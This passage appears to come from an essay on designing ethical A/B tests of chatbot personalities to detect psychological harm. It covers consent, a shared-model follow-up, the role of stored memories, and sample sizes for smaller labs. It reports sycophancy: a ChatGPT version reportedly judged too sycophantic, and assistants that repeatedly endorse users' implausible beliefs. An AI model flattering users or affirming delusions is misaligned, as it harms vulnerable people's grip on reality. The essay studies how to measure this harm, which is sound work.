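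Exposing people to a suspected harm without asking them raises an ethical problem, because few users know they are in an A/B test and accepting terms of service is weak consent to a psychological experiment. One reply is that a full release without a test exposes everyone to the same risk and teaches the company less. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released HH, and the company still can't say how many of them it harmed. Testing the new version on 1.8 million people would have exposed less than 0.4% as many and could have produced an answer.

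The reply is convincing only if the company would otherwise release the new version and has no strong reason to think it harmful. Doctors apply a similar standard in trials, randomising patients only if experts are unsure which treatment is better. If a lab's own specialists have concluded that a character is too sycophantic, as OpenAI's Model Behavior team reportedly did with HH, the lab can fix it and has no good reason to test it on two million people.

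Asking everyone for full consent would make the test more ethical but less informative. People who are becoming paranoid may be the least likely to volunteer for a study, and they are among those the lab most needs to observe. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that long tests of the assistant's character are under way, let them opt out, exclude minors and ask for separate consent to the surveys. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change their minds during a study. Anyone who shows signs of a crisis should get the safest response available, whichever test group they are in, and still be counted in the results.

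### Giving both groups the same model

At the end of the test, the lab gives both groups the same model for a month or two, much as Google showed everyone the same ads. If the groups still differ after the switch, the earlier character had a lasting effect, such as changing a belief or a friendship. The shared model should be whichever version the results suggest is safer.

Stored memories complicate this comparison, because the shared model would still read what the old characters wrote. The lab can deal with this by hiding the memories from the test period for a random half of each group. Suppose that, at the end of the test, 3% of people with the new character and 2% of those with the old one regularly ask the assistant to confirm an implausible belief. A month after the switch, the results are:

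| Memories from the test | Had the new character | Had the old character | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.8 points |
| Hidden | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |

Most of the remaining gap depends on stored memories, so the lab could shrink it by clearing or correcting them. The last 0.2 points reflect a change in the users, which a software update can't undo.

The switch may also upset people, as the approaching end of the trial seems to have done in Kirk and colleagues' study. The lab should warn people in advance, offer support and wait several weeks before drawing conclusions, so that it doesn't confuse grief over the lost character with harm the character did earlier. It should still record the grief, which shows how attached people had become.

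### What a smaller lab could do

A company with a million users could put 500,000 in each group, enough to rule out a rise in psychosis or mania of about 19% or more. A company with only 50,000 users in total could not rule out even a 50% rise, and it should say so openly. Finding no cases among a few thousand people would prove little. Even if 10,000 people use a new character and none develops a delusion, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would be 300,000 people among a billion.

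A test could instead measure something more common that tends to come before the harm. Suppose 2% of users have conversations in which the assistant repeatedly endorses an implausible belief. Ruling out a 10% increase in that figure would take about 61,000 users per group. Nobody has established how closely such conversations predict later crises, so passing this test would be weaker evidence than measuring the harm directly.

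A consented trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues is also feasible, because about 2,000 people are enough to usefully study outcomes such as loneliness and attachment. The researchers had ethics committee approval, gave weekly debriefs and put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which participants used only to report technical problems. In the end, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. A small lab could follow up for longer by contacting people again several months after a month of regular use.

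Several small labs that use the same definitions could also pool their results. Ten labs with 180,000 users in each group would have the 1.8 million per group that the worked example requires. They would be testing different characters, so the combined result would apply to a type of change, such as making an assistant warmer, and could miss one lab's unusually harmful version. Until such pooled results exist, a small lab that can't adequately test a large change could make a smaller one or keep its current character.
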